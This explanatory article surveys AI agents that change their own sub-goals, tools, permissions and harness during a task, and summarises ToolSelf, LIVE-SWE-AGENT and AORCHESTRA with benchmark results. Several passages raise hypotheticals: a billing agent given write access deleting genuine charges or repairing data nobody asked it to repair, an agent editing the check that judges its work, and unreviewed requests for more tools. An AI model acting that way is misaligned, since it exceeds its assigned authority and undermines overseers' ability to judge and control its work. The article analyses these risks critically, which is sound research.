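# AI agents that change their own goals, tools and strategy while they work

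## What an agent is made of, and what can change while it works

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model takes an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, responds to the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task. The software also gives the model a goal, tools, background knowledge and a way of working. For most agents, developers choose these settings before the task begins and keep them fixed until it ends. In some newer systems, the agent can change the settings during the task by swapping one tool for another, rewriting its own instructions or editing the program that runs it. In others, a separate, higher-level component makes the changes. Researchers disagree about who should be able to make these changes, and about whether they make agents more reliable or mainly harder to supervise.

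### The loop and the harness

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a log file, and it retains nothing from one call to the next. The loop carries out actions such as opening the file for the model, and puts earlier text back into its input.

Suppose a company tells an agent to find out why its nightly billing report is wrong. The software sends the model this instruction with a description of each tool it may call. The model produces a line or two of reasoning (the totals went wrong last week, so the job's log is the place to start) and a structured request to search the log. The software runs the search, adds the matching lines to the existing text, and sends it all back to the model. A 2022 method called ReAct gave this cycle of thought, action and observation its standard form, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* still describes such a loop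 as the core of every agent. In the version that the AI company Anthropic documents, the cycle stops when the model responds without calling a tool. Answering a question about which files are in a folder might take two or three turns, while reworking a login module and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls over many turns.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment. This excludes the model's weights and what the agent works on, such as a codebase. Some writers use the older word "scaffold" for the prompts and tool definitions that exist before the run starts, and "harness" for the program that executes them. Gertler and colleagues drop this distinction because a running harness keeps reassembling the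 scaffold's contents.

*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) also distinguishes the harness from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent. In the billing case, the logs and the database are the environment, the cloud service that rents out the agent is the platform, and the harness is the code that determines whether a requested query runs. The harness also holds the memory, the time limits, the permissions and the checks on finished work. Gertler and colleagues count eight harness components in all.

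Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-app programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. The sample is small and the two harnesses may not have used equal computing effort, so the exact sixfold ratio deserves little weight. It is harder to doubt that the choice of harness can matter a good deal.

### The configuration and its five parts

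Much of a harness can stay fixed while an agent works. The configuration, meaning the settings in force at a given moment, changes most readily. *ToolSelf* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the working agent reconfigures itself mid-task. It defines the configuration as C = (q, σ, T, K, m), where q is the sub-goal, σ the strategy, T the toolbox, K the knowledge and m the mode of context management.

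| Part | What it settles | A change in the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal (q) | What the agent is trying to achieve now | From "find the first night with a wrong total" to "find which charges appear twice that night" |
| Strategy (σ) | How it goes about the work | From reading the log top to bottom to comparing a good night with a bad one |
| Toolbox (T) | Which tools it can call | A tool for running short calculations joins the log search |
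| Knowledge (K) | The facts, constraints and earlier findings it has to hand | A note that the fault began on the night the job moved to a new server |
| Context management (m) | How much of its past steps the model still sees, and in what form | A summary replaces the raw log lines from the first hour |

The model's next thought and action depend on its weights, the overall task, the configuration, and the part of the history that the context-management mode includes. Changing the configuration therefore changes the agent's behaviour without changing the weights. Any configuration change after the task has begun is called a reconfiguration, and the work between two reconfigurations is called a stage.

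Context management is the least familiar item on the list. It matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recognises most of its diagnostic output as irrelevant but still receives the same output from its harness at every step. Because the harness is fixed, the agent can't filter out this output, which keeps taking up space until the task ends.

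The five-part list omits permissions, the rules on which actions run automatically, which need approval and which the harness blocks. These rules are part of the harness but not of the configuration as Zhou and colleagues define it, and what an agent can do depends on them at least as much as on its tools.

### Choosing a tool, writing a tool, widening a permission

An agent that "gains a tool" may have done something routine. Developers often prepare a tool pool, a larger set from which each stage's toolbox comes. If they have reviewed everything in the pool, picking a new tool from it introduces no unfamiliar code, but it can still create an unfamiliar combination. For example, a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email are each fairly harmless alone, but an agent with both could email customer records to the wrong people.

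Writing a new tool is a bigger step, since the code did not exist when anyone last checked the system. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, an agent investigating a service incident builds itself a diagnostic tool, changes how the harness assembles its context, and continues the investigation. How much power this adds depends on what the agent could already do. An agent with a command line could have written the same code as a throwaway script, so the new tool may introduce bugs without giving the agent any new authority. Krentsel and colleagues accept that scripts and tools can accomplish similar things, but they say the harness can build a tool directly into what the model sees, whereas a script is useful only if the model keeps track of it.

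Widening a permission can give an agent more authority without adding any code. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the sandbox, the technical boundary around what the agent's code can reach, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. A process can stay within an intact sandbox and still destroy files it should not have touched.

The invented billing agent, for example, starts with read-only log search, which lets it find out when the totals went wrong and whether the job crashed. It can do little damage with this tool, though it might give a mistaken explanation or copy a customer's details from a log line into its notes.

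The logs show that the job ran normally, so the fault probably lies in the data, and the agent adds a database-query tool from the approved pool. The tool connects through a read-only account. The agent can now compare the report with the individual charges and find that some customers appear twice. But it can also read every other customer's record, and a badly written query can slow the database for everyone else.

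Then the account behind the tool gains write access. The agent can now delete the duplicate charges and rerun the report. It can also delete genuine charges, or correct the totals without fixing what causes the duplicates. The toolbox hasn't changed, so a log of toolboxes would not show this increase in the agent's power, which is the largest so far. The job has also shifted, because the company asked why the report was wrong and the agent can now repair it, a different task that nobody assigned.

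Changing a test is a separate kind of change because it alters the standard for judging the agent's work. If the agent edits the check that compares the report with the ledger, its powers over the database stay the same. Gertler and colleagues object to calling all of these changes "self-improvement" because new information alters the model's input, a new test alters how someone judges the result, and a new tool or permission alters what the agent can do and where.

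### Who makes the change, and how long it lasts

Different actors can make the same change to an agent's configuration. In the billing case, the inner agent, which does the work, might add the query tool itself. An orchestrator might read the inner agent's findings and restart it with a different set of tools, or an on-call engineer might make the change by hand. These actors differ mainly in what they know. The inner agent has the log lines in its context, and the orchestrator has a report about them. The engineer may have read neither but knows that the auditors arrive on Thursday.

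Different parties can also request, approve and carry out a change. For example, an agent can ask for write access, an engineer can grant it, and the harness can apply it. Some harnesses let developers add an approval step. Anthropic's supports hooks, which are small programs that can alter or block a tool call before it runs. According to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), most current systems still depend on humans to rewrite memory rules, stored skills and execution logic after something has failed.

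Changes also differ in how long they last. A within-run change ends with the task, while a lasting change persists and affects later tasks. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls these intra-test-time and inter-test-time evolution, as does *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026). However, Gao and colleagues define a self-evolving agent partly by the persistent effect of its updates, so an agent that changes its tools for only one task is a borderline case, though they do not enforce a strict cut-off.

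Lasting changes often come from an outer loop that runs around the agent's ordinary one. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides this outer loop into four steps: diagnose recurring failures across many recorded runs, propose a patch to the harness, validate the patch on other tasks, and deploy it. Either the agent's own model or a separate one can write the patch. Changes made during a task can also last. Krentsel and colleagues' agent edits its harness in the middle of a task and can keep the edits for similar tasks afterwards.

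The effects of a setting can outlast the setting itself. If the billing agent's write access expires at midnight, the charges it deleted at eleven are still gone. A saved note that duplicates in the billing table are safe to delete could also mislead the agent months later, without any change in its permissions.

### Origins in self-adaptive software

Software that adjusts itself is older than language models. Kephart and Chess (2003) wrote *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* at IBM, which feared that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to run. They proposed pairing each managed element, such as a database or a printer, with a manager that monitors it, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it. In their example, an upgrade to accounting software installs five modules. Minutes later, tests find faulty output in three of them, so the system goes back to its old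 version, identifies the module that caused the fault and sends a ticket to a human developer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, still distinguish between a managed system that does the job and a managing system that adjusts it.

Early language-model agents, which appeared from 2022, mostly lacked the managing half. Liu recounts that in the workflows of 2023 and 2024, developers scripted the steps and called the model at set points. As models improved, developers let them choose their own steps, but usually within settings fixed before the task. Kephart and Chess had expected the line between manager and managed element to blur and perhaps vanish. An agent that rewrites its own configuration is an example, and much of the current debate is about whether losing that line is a good idea.

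### What fixed settings cost

If an agent's settings cannot change while it works, whoever sets it up must choose between a specialised and a general agent at the outset. A specialised agent gets a short list of tools and detailed guidance for one kind of job, so it has fewer ways to go wrong at each step but is poorly suited to anything else. A general agent gets a long list of tools and vague guidance, so it can attempt almost any job but must choose among more options at every turn, with less help. In the billing task, a log-search specialist would fail as soon as the trail led into the database. A generalist able to finish the task would need database access from the start, including write access if it might have to make repairs. A fixed general agent therefore holds its broadest permissions for the whole task.

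The penalty for using a general-purpose harness appears to be substantial in some kinds of work and very small in others. Gertler and colleagues report that on the hard tasks of CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% in a harness designed for the benchmark and 6.7% in the general-purpose AutoGPT, though the two harnesses differ in more than their breadth. Zhou and colleagues compared specialist and generalist agents using a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B. The specialist SWE-Agent fixed 14.2% of a set of software bugs and the generalist OpenHands fixed 14.1%. On a set of research questions, two search specialists scored 42% and 46%, against 36% for OpenHands.

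Even a carefully chosen configuration may not suit the whole of a long task, because the task passes through stages with different needs. A configuration that works in the first hour may be wrong for the third. Shah and Kathrotia also report that a harness tuned for one model often does worse with another, so even a good fixed design can become less effective when its owner upgrades the model.

There are four competing positions on how an agent's configuration should change, if at all. The first is to let the working agent reconfigure itself, since it has seen the most of the task. The second is to have a separate orchestrator set up each inner agent and read its results. The third, more ambitious, is to let agents rewrite their own software and keep the changes for later tasks. The fourth and most cautious is to keep configurations fixed, or to allow a change only if it is approved by a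 person or passes a check that the agent cannot edit.

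## The case for letting the working agent reconfigure itself

An agent in the middle of a task sees the evidence directly, while an orchestrator relies on reports, which leave things out. Zhou and colleagues therefore think that changing its own setup should be one of the working agent's ordinary actions, like running a search, because that agent is the first to see evidence that the setup no longer fits.

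They compare this with three other ways of adapting an agent. A developer or an optimising program can tailor the configuration in advance, but it then stays fixed. A planner can divide the job among specialised workers, but it receives only summaries of their findings, which leave out details. An add-on can adjust a single setting, for example by trimming the tool list or compressing the history, but it leaves the other settings unchanged.

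Zhou and colleagues also argue that self-reconfiguration is easier to train. If a planner writes the configuration and a worker carries it out, it is hard to know which one to correct when a task fails. When one model does both, the record of a task contains both kinds of decision, and training can adjust them together.

All of this assumes that an agent can tell when its setup is the problem. An agent that has misread the question may also be wrong about which tools it needs, and in this design nothing else checks its judgement.

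### How a change happens, step by step

ToolSelf is an ordinary agent of the thought-action-observation type with two extra tools. One ends the task. The other, the reconfiguration tool, begins a change of configuration. A run goes like this:

1. The model receives the main task Q and a list of every available tool, and writes the first configuration, C = (q, σ, T, K, m).
2. It works on the sub-goal q with the tools in T. Its prompt restricts it to the current sub-goal and supplies the main task only for orientation.
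3. At some point the agent finishes the sub-goal, or judges that its strategy, tools, knowledge or context management no longer suit what comes next. It then writes a stage summary H of what it did and found, and a request r = (q′, ρ, δ). Here q′ is the proposed next sub-goal, ρ the reason for the change, and δ the adjustments it wants in the other settings.
4. The reconfiguration tool files the summary with those of earlier stages and returns a specification, z = (γ, Q, r, T_all, H_all). This contains a prompt γ that lays down the format of a configuration, the main task, the agent's own request, the full tool pool and all the stage summaries so far.
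5. The same model, with the stage it has just worked through still in its context, writes the next configuration.
6. The software starts a fresh agent under that configuration, with an empty local history. What the new agent knows about earlier stages is whatever the knowledge field K contains.

The cycle repeats until the agent calls the tool that ends the task. In the billing case, the agent's request might include the sub-goal "find which charges appear twice", with the reason that the data must be at fault because the job ran normally. In the same request, the agent might ask for a database-query tool and a note of the date the job moved servers.

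The reconfiguration tool records a summary and returns a form for the model to fill in, so the model makes the decisions. The form's instructions are to adopt the model's own proposed sub-goal wherever possible and to replace it only if it is entirely irrelevant to the task. Step 5 therefore adds detail to the request but does little to check it.

After the restart, the model no longer sees any of the web pages, error messages or false starts from the finished stage. For the knowledge field, it can copy all the stage summaries or condense them. This keeps the input short but loses anything the agent left out of its summary. Zhou and colleagues criticise planners for losing information through repeated summaries, but ToolSelf also passes summaries from one stage to the next. Its advantage, which is narrower than the general argument suggests, is that the model that writes the new configuration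 has seen the raw material, even though the agent that then works under it has not.

The context-management setting m has two values, basic and truncation. In the basic mode, once the visible text passes 25,600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the harness clears the older history and keeps the ten most recent cycles. The truncation mode is for work with very long outputs, such as editing code or reading PDFs. It truncates long older messages and replaces all but the ten latest tool results with placeholders.

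### Why the agent sees the full tool pool only while reconfiguring

During a stage, the agent sees only the tools in its current toolbox and the two management tools. It sees the full pool only after asking for a change, and it can then choose tools from the pool for its next toolbox but cannot call them directly.

Zhou and colleagues separate the two phases so that the agent has a specialist's short tool list and doesn't see the lengthy instructions for writing configurations, which could interfere with the task. The drawback is that the agent has to notice it is missing something before it can see what is available.

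The pool in their experiments has six tools: web search, a web-page reader, a Python interpreter, a command line, a file editor and a file analyser. Each toolbox must contain two to five of them. Hiding a few tools out of six saves little context. It would probably matter more with a pool of several hundred, where the descriptions alone could crowd out the task, but the experiments were not run with a pool that large.

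Hiding a tool also does not withhold permission to use it. The agent can get any tool in the pool by asking for it, and no person or separate program reviews the request.

### An astronaut question in five stages

Zhou and colleagues give an example from GAIA, whose questions for general-purpose assistants require web browsing, calculation and reading files. NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006 shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. The assistant must find which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA selection group spent the least time in space, excluding those who never flew, and how many minutes that was. The question is at GAIA's highest difficulty level.

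| Stage | Sub-goal | Change of tools | What the agent carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the astronauts | Starts with web search, page reader, Python and file editor | The smaller astronaut is Conrad, and the other is Bean |
| 2 | Find Conrad's group | Command line replaces file editor | Conrad belongs to Group 2 |
| 3 | List the group | None | Group 2 had nine members |
| 4 | Collect their times in space | None | Ed White spent 5,876 minutes in space, Elliot See none |
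| 5 | Check and answer | Drops the command line | White's figure is confirmed |

The agent correctly answered "White; 5876". The answer would have been See if the question had not excluded people who never flew.

Changing tools contributed very little to this. The agent had search, the page reader and Python throughout, and nothing in its sub-goals suggests that it needed the file editor or the command line. The sub-goal and the notes changed at every stage, and an agent that kept a to-do list and a page of findings might have done just as well.

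Another of their examples shows more adaptation. The agent had to find which two countries in ASEAN, the bloc of Southeast Asian states, have capitals farthest apart. It twice failed to get the capitals from the bloc's Wikipedia page, the second time using more explicit parsing, then switched to each country's page. Once it had the coordinates, it dropped the web tools and computed the distances. The researchers picked both examples from successful runs, so the examples show how the mechanism works but not how often it succeeds.

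### Training a model to reconfigure

ToolSelf works with an unmodified model, but Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in two stages. In the first, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, attempted 200 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 visual mathematics problems. The researchers kept only the 162 successful runs, which averaged 8.7 reconfigurations each, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them.

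The second stage was practice. The small model attempted 624 tasks four times each, and scoring scripts marked each of the 2,496 runs as a success or a failure. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only this yes-or-no label, then made the outputs in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. It measures the shift against a frozen copy of the model from the end of the imitation stage. For an output x, the quantity that KTO pushes up or down is

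log [p(x) / p_ref(x)],

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to x and p_ref the probability under the frozen copy.

The probability of a whole run breaks into parts:

p(run) = p(C₀) × ∏ p(ξᵢ | Q, Cᵢ) × ∏ p(Cᵢ₊₁ | Q, Cᵢ, ξᵢ, zᵢ).

ξᵢ stands for all the thoughts, actions and results of stage i. The first factor covers the opening configuration, the first product the work done under each configuration, and the second product each choice of a new one. Since one model makes all of these choices, the same signal can train it on all of them.

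Zhou and colleagues give every stage and configuration in a run the same label as the whole run. Nobody can score a reconfiguration when it happens, because it may not be clear until stage 5 whether dropping the search tool at stage 2 was wise. The labels are noisy, since a foolish change gets reinforced if the run succeeds anyway, and a sensible one gets discouraged if the run fails for some other reason. Some of this noise should average out over enough runs, but the method never identifies which change made the difference. It also rewards only success at the task, so a configuration that reached the right answer with far more access than it needed would earn the same credit as one with only the access it needed.

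### Results and costs

The tests used five sets of tasks: 200 FRAMES questions held back from training, 100 deep-search questions from the xbench benchmark, GAIA's public validation questions, the 103 GAIA validation questions that need only a web browser, and 300 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The fixed agent in the comparison is ToolSelf without the reconfiguration tool.

| Task set (% correct) | Fixed, 14B | ToolSelf, 14B | Fixed, 8B | ToolSelf, 8B | ToolSelf, 8B, trained |
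|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | 38.0 | 61.5 | 21.0 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
| xbench | 13.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| GAIA, web-only | 33.0 | 47.6 | 19.4 | 41.8 | 50.5 |
| GAIA, all | 32.1 | 43.0 | 19.7 | 35.2 | 44.2 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 13.3 | 17.8 | 10.1 | 14.1 | not reported |
| Average of five | 25.9 | 37.8 | 15.2 | 31.0 | |

Without any training, ToolSelf outscored both the specialised and the general agents on every set at both model sizes. With the 14B model, scores rose by 23.5 points on FRAMES but only 4.5 on bug-fixing. That difference makes sense if the benefit comes from splitting up a long search and keeping notes. Bug-fixing needs much the same tools throughout, and in the one coding run that Zhou and colleagues describe in detail, the toolbox stayed the same through all four stages.

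Five repeat runs of the 14B version suggest that its published scores involved some luck. They are above the repeat-run mean on all five sets, and average 37.8% compared with 36.5% for the repeat runs. Even the repeat-run average is far above the fixed agent's 25.9%.

The main reported gain for the trained version is from 16.5% to 45.3%, averaged over four sets and excluding bug-fixing. Adding ToolSelf to the untrained model accounted for 18.8 of those 28.8 points, imitation for 3.8 and practice for 6.2. The fixed agent in this comparison had no training of its own, so the 28.8-point gain reflects both the mechanism and the training.

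Imitation alone raised the overall GAIA score only from 35.2% to 35.8%, and scores on the two harder levels fell. Practice raised the overall score to 44.2% while the average number of reconfigurations per task dropped from 6.3 to 5.7, which suggests that the model learned to make better changes. None of the training questions came from GAIA or xbench, so the improvement wasn't limited to the material the model had practised on.

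After training, a separate judge model also found sub-goals about verifying results in 85% of GAIA runs, up from 70%, and sub-goals that changed approach in 52%, up from 35%. But the judge read only the list of sub-goals, so its counts don't show whether the agent properly carried out the checks it planned.

Self-reconfiguration also takes more computing. On GAIA, the 8B fixed agent used about 9,500 tokens per task and ToolSelf about 30,300. The fixed agent took around eight steps whether the question was easy or hard, while ToolSelf took about six on the easiest level and 34 on the hardest, where it used 71,000 tokens per task. Some of ToolSelf's advantage may therefore come from working longer, since an agent with a series of sub-goals has more reason to continue. Zhou and colleagues deny that extra computing explains the gains, but the two agents did not have equal computing budgets. Their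 view does get some support from Co-Sight, a specialised search agent that used more tokens than ToolSelf but was less accurate. It used between 229,000 and 315,000 tokens per GAIA task and got 28.1% of the web-only questions right with the 8B model, against ToolSelf's 41.8%.

The ToolSelf paper also tested the 8B agent on GAIA with limits on the number of reconfigurations. The agent scored 18.2% with at most two, 32.7% with at most eight, 33.9% with at most sixteen, and 35.2% with at most thirty. The paper interprets this as evidence that reconfiguration is useful, and more so on harder tasks. The large gain between two and eight is mostly a result of the design, though. The agent may work only on its current sub-goal and must reconfigure to reach the next one. The average task takes more than six reconfigurations, so a limit of two stops many tasks partway through. At that limit, ToolSelf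 does slightly worse than the fixed agent, which scored 19.7%.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The one larger model tested, MiniMax-M2.5, has 230 billion parameters, and its GAIA score rose from 33.3% to 44.2%. This makes it less likely that only small models benefit. Frontier models might benefit more if they choose better configurations, or less if they already keep track of sub-goals and findings without a formal mechanism.

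Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and cost but ran no safety test. They note that more capable tool use could amplify errors and unsafe actions, and advise anyone deploying such an agent to add human supervision, limits on each task, sandboxed tools and monitoring.

### Which settings make the difference

Zhou and colleagues removed the five settings from the 8B agent one at a time and reran GAIA to find out which ones matter.

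| Setting removed | GAIA score (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | |
| Knowledge | 27.3 | 7.9 |
| Sub-goal | 30.9 | 4.3 |
| Toolbox | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Context management | 33.9 | 1.3 |
| Strategy | 34.5 | 0.7 |

They conclude that knowledge and sub-goals are the most critical and that the other three play complementary roles in harder tasks. The results support this only for knowledge. When they ran the 14B version on GAIA five times, its score had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If the 8B version is about as variable, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points by chance. The losses for sub-goals, toolbox, context management and strategy are all well within that range. The loss for knowledge stands out, partly because the score on the middle difficulty level fell from 36.0% to 22.1%.

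The claim about harder tasks rests on very few questions. Each reduced version scored lower than the full version on the hardest level, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 26 questions, of which the full version got three right and the reduced versions got one or two.

ToolSelf erases the local history at every restart and replaces it only with the knowledge field. Without that field, an agent starts each stage with no record of what it found earlier, and almost any agent would do worse in that position. The result for knowledge therefore shows that the field is necessary once the history is gone, but the test does not compare using the field with keeping the history.

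The evidence is weakest that the agent gains by choosing its own tools, which is the idea most people would associate with self-reconfiguration. The agent does choose sensibly, selecting the Python interpreter 94% of the time and web search 37% on GAIA's coding tasks, and search 83% of the time and Python 48% on browsing tasks. But removing the toolbox setting lowered the score by only 1.9 points, which could be noise.

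### Agents that write their own tools

ToolSelf can only pick tools from a fixed pool. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with a command line and writes any other tools it needs while it fixes a software bug. The agent builds on mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives a model a codebase, a description of the bug and the ability to run commands. The model runs one command at a time, up to a limit of 250 steps or $3.

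Xia and colleagues changed almost nothing except the text the model reads. In the opening prompt, they explain how to save a Python script and use it as a tool, ask the model to make at least a simple editing tool, and note that tools can be specific to the current task. After each command's output, the software adds a reminder to review the work so far and decide whether a new tool would help. The loop is unchanged, and the agent has no new powers because the unmodified version had the same command line.

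Some of the tools do ordinary jobs with better feedback. A common editing command, sed, reports success even when the text it was meant to replace isn't in the file, so an agent can carry on as if it had made the change. The agent's own editing script prints a warning when this happens. Its search script skips irrelevant folders and stops after 20 matches, which keeps the model's context from filling up with results.

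Other tools fit a single problem. One bug in Open Library, a project that catalogues books, involved MARC files, which store library records in a format that is hard for people to read. The agent wrote a script to print the files legibly and used it to inspect the test cases. For a bug in a program written in the Go language, it wrote a small analyser that finds definitions and references, and then fixed the bug, which the best earlier agent had not fixed. Xia and colleagues argue that an agent could hardly have prepared such tools in advance, because it would see the need for a MARC reader only after working on the bug for some time.

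The agent was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that human developers had checked. The scores for the plain agent came from published results.

| Model | Plain agent (%) | With tool writing (%) | Average cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 | 75.4 | $0.56 → $0.68 |
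| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | $0.46 → $0.48 |

The gains of three to five points are modest, but all four models improved, and at similar cost. The comparison is therefore cleaner than ToolSelf's, where the agent used three times as many tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.8% when it could write its own tools and 43.6% in SWE-agent, a harness of nearly 7,000 lines with hand-made tools for viewing and editing files.

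It is less clear that the tools caused the improvement. On a random 50 of the Verified problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% as a plain agent, 64% when the opening prompt invited it to write tools, and 76% when the reminder also followed each step. Nearly all of the gain came with the reminder, yet the number of tools per bug rose only from 2.9 to 3.3. Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads the model to write tools that suit the bug better. That may be right, but reviewing its work at every step could help the model even without tools, and they did not test the reminder by itself. The method also looks better on this sample than on the full 500 problems, where the gain was 4.8 points rather than 14.

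Weaker models can do much worse when they write tools. On the same 50 problems, GPT-5-nano's solve rate fell from 44% to 14%, because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 60% to 58%, while GPT-5's rose from 60% to 68%. Xia and colleagues infer that tool writing will become more valuable as models improve.

An outside test complicates that forecast. In *AgentSPEX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the plain and tool-writing agents on SWE-bench Verified with two newer models. The tool-writing agent was slightly ahead with Claude Opus 4.5, at 78.0% against 76.8%, but behind with the later Opus 4.6, at 71.2% against 75.6%, a difference of 22 bugs out of 500. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival system, in which developers write the workflow in advance, and it scored 77.2% with Opus 4.5 and 77.0% with Opus 4.6. The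 result goes against the expected trend and fits Shah and Kathrotia's observation that a harness tuned for one model often does worse with another. But it is one comparison from a competitor, and it doesn't prove that stronger models no longer benefit from writing their own tools.

### Where those scores stand now

In November 2025, Xia and colleagues could claim the best result on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and the Live-SWE-agent project raised its figure to 79.2% that month by switching to Claude Opus 4.5. Both results are now well below the top reported score, which was 95.0% in June 2026, for Claude Fable 5 (Digital Applied, 2026).

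Scores on SWE-Bench Pro have risen even faster. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported about 23% for the best models when the benchmark came out, roughly half of what Live-SWE-agent later scored. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* reports that by November 2026 the top score was 61.5% in Scale AI's own runs, which used the same harness for every model, and 89.9% among scores reported by developers, for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between those two scores reflects differences in both models and harnesses. Still, better models have raised scores on these benchmarks far more than tool writing did.

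The benchmarks have lost credibility in the meantime. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name the bug report never mentions. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could also recite the official fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, a sign that these had been in its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, as Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*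 (2026) reported.

These flaws distort the absolute scores more than the comparison between an agent that writes tools and one that doesn't, since both use the same model and face the same faulty tests. But they still make the comparison less clear, because a model that has memorised the official fix gains little from a new tool, and a test that requires an unstated function name can reject a good patch from either version. The three-to-five-point gain therefore comes from problems that were neither memorised nor broken, and the effect on those alone could be larger.

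Repeating the comparison with a current model would take little work. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent, the plain agent that Live-SWE-agent extends, as its default for comparing models on the Verified set, so any model listed there already has a baseline result and only the Live-SWE-agent run is missing.

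## The case for a separate orchestrator that sets up each inner agent

In ToolSelf, one model both configures itself and does the work. The alternative is for a separate orchestrator to set the goals and tools for each inner agent, so that the agent doing the task never decides what it may use next. In the billing case, the agent reading the log could report that the fault probably lies in the data. The orchestrator would decide whether that justifies database access and, if so, give it to a fresh agent with a new brief.

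Using a separate orchestrator might improve performance, because each inner agent starts with only what it needs for its part of the task. It might also limit what an inner agent can do after misreading the task or following a malicious instruction on a web page, because the agent cannot give itself more tools. Researchers have mostly tested the effect on performance.

Zhou and colleagues cite Magentic-One, a Microsoft system from 2024, as an example of the pattern. Its orchestrator kept a task ledger, which held the known facts, the facts still to look up, educated guesses and a plan. It also kept a progress ledger, which tracked whether the task was finished, whether the team was repeating itself, and which agent should act next. After several steps without progress, the orchestrator revised its facts and wrote a new plan. But it could not redesign the team, so the web-browsing agent, the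 file reader and the programmer kept the same tools throughout.

### Building an inner agent from four settings

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe an orchestrator that creates its workers as it goes. They treat any agent as a tuple of four settings,

Φ = (I, C, T, M),

where I is the instruction, including what counts as success, C the context, T the tools and M the language model. The instruction covers what ToolSelf calls the sub-goal and strategy, and the context does the job of ToolSelf's knowledge field. Choosing the model is new. A ToolSelf agent can change almost everything about its setup except the model that runs it.

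The orchestrator fits the same description, but its only tools are Delegate(Φ), which starts an inner agent with the chosen settings, and Finish(y), which submits the answer y. It cannot search the web, run a command or open a file. A task proceeds as follows:

1. The orchestrator reads the task, the results of earlier attempts and a price list of the available models.
2. It calls Delegate, and the software starts an inner agent with the chosen model, tools, instruction and context.
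3. The inner agent works for up to 50 steps and returns a result, any useful files or references, and any errors.
4. Another model reads the record of those steps and condenses it into five to ten points on what the agent completed and what remains.
5. The orchestrator either delegates again or finishes. It has ten attempts in all.

Ruan and colleagues set the orchestrator the goal of maximising

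E[1{success} − λ · cost],

which is the chance of success minus a penalty for spending. A developer who cares more about the bill chooses a larger λ.

The experiments used less of this freedom than the design allows. Only the GAIA prompt lets the orchestrator choose tools, and it offers five: web search, a page reader, image analysis, audio analysis and Python or shell execution. On the two programming benchmarks, every inner agent gets the same tools. In the main comparison, each version of the system had only one model available for its inner agents. The main scores therefore mostly reflect the value of writing good instructions and selecting context, and provide very little evidence about choosing tools.

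### A failed delegation and the one that followed

Ruan and colleagues publish every decision the orchestrator made on one GAIA question. The question is about a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art named after that year's Chinese zodiac animal. The task is to find how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" shown there have a visible hand. The correct answer is 11.

The orchestrator's first brief contained incorrect catalogue numbers that the model had supplied from memory. The inner agent identified the exhibition but reported that the numbers belonged to unrelated works, and it returned no reliable count. The orchestrator then set up a second agent.

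| Setting | First delegation | Second delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Examine twelve figures, probably Tang dynasty ceramics, numbered 1975.1.784 to 795 | Establish which set the exhibition included, perhaps 02.18.730a to l, then count the visible hands |
| Context | 2015 was the Year of the Ram, and the museum owns a famous zodiac set | The exhibition's title and dates, a warning not to use the old numbers, and a note that such figures often hide their hands in their sleeves |
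| Tools | None named | None named |
| Model | "model_1" | "model_1" |

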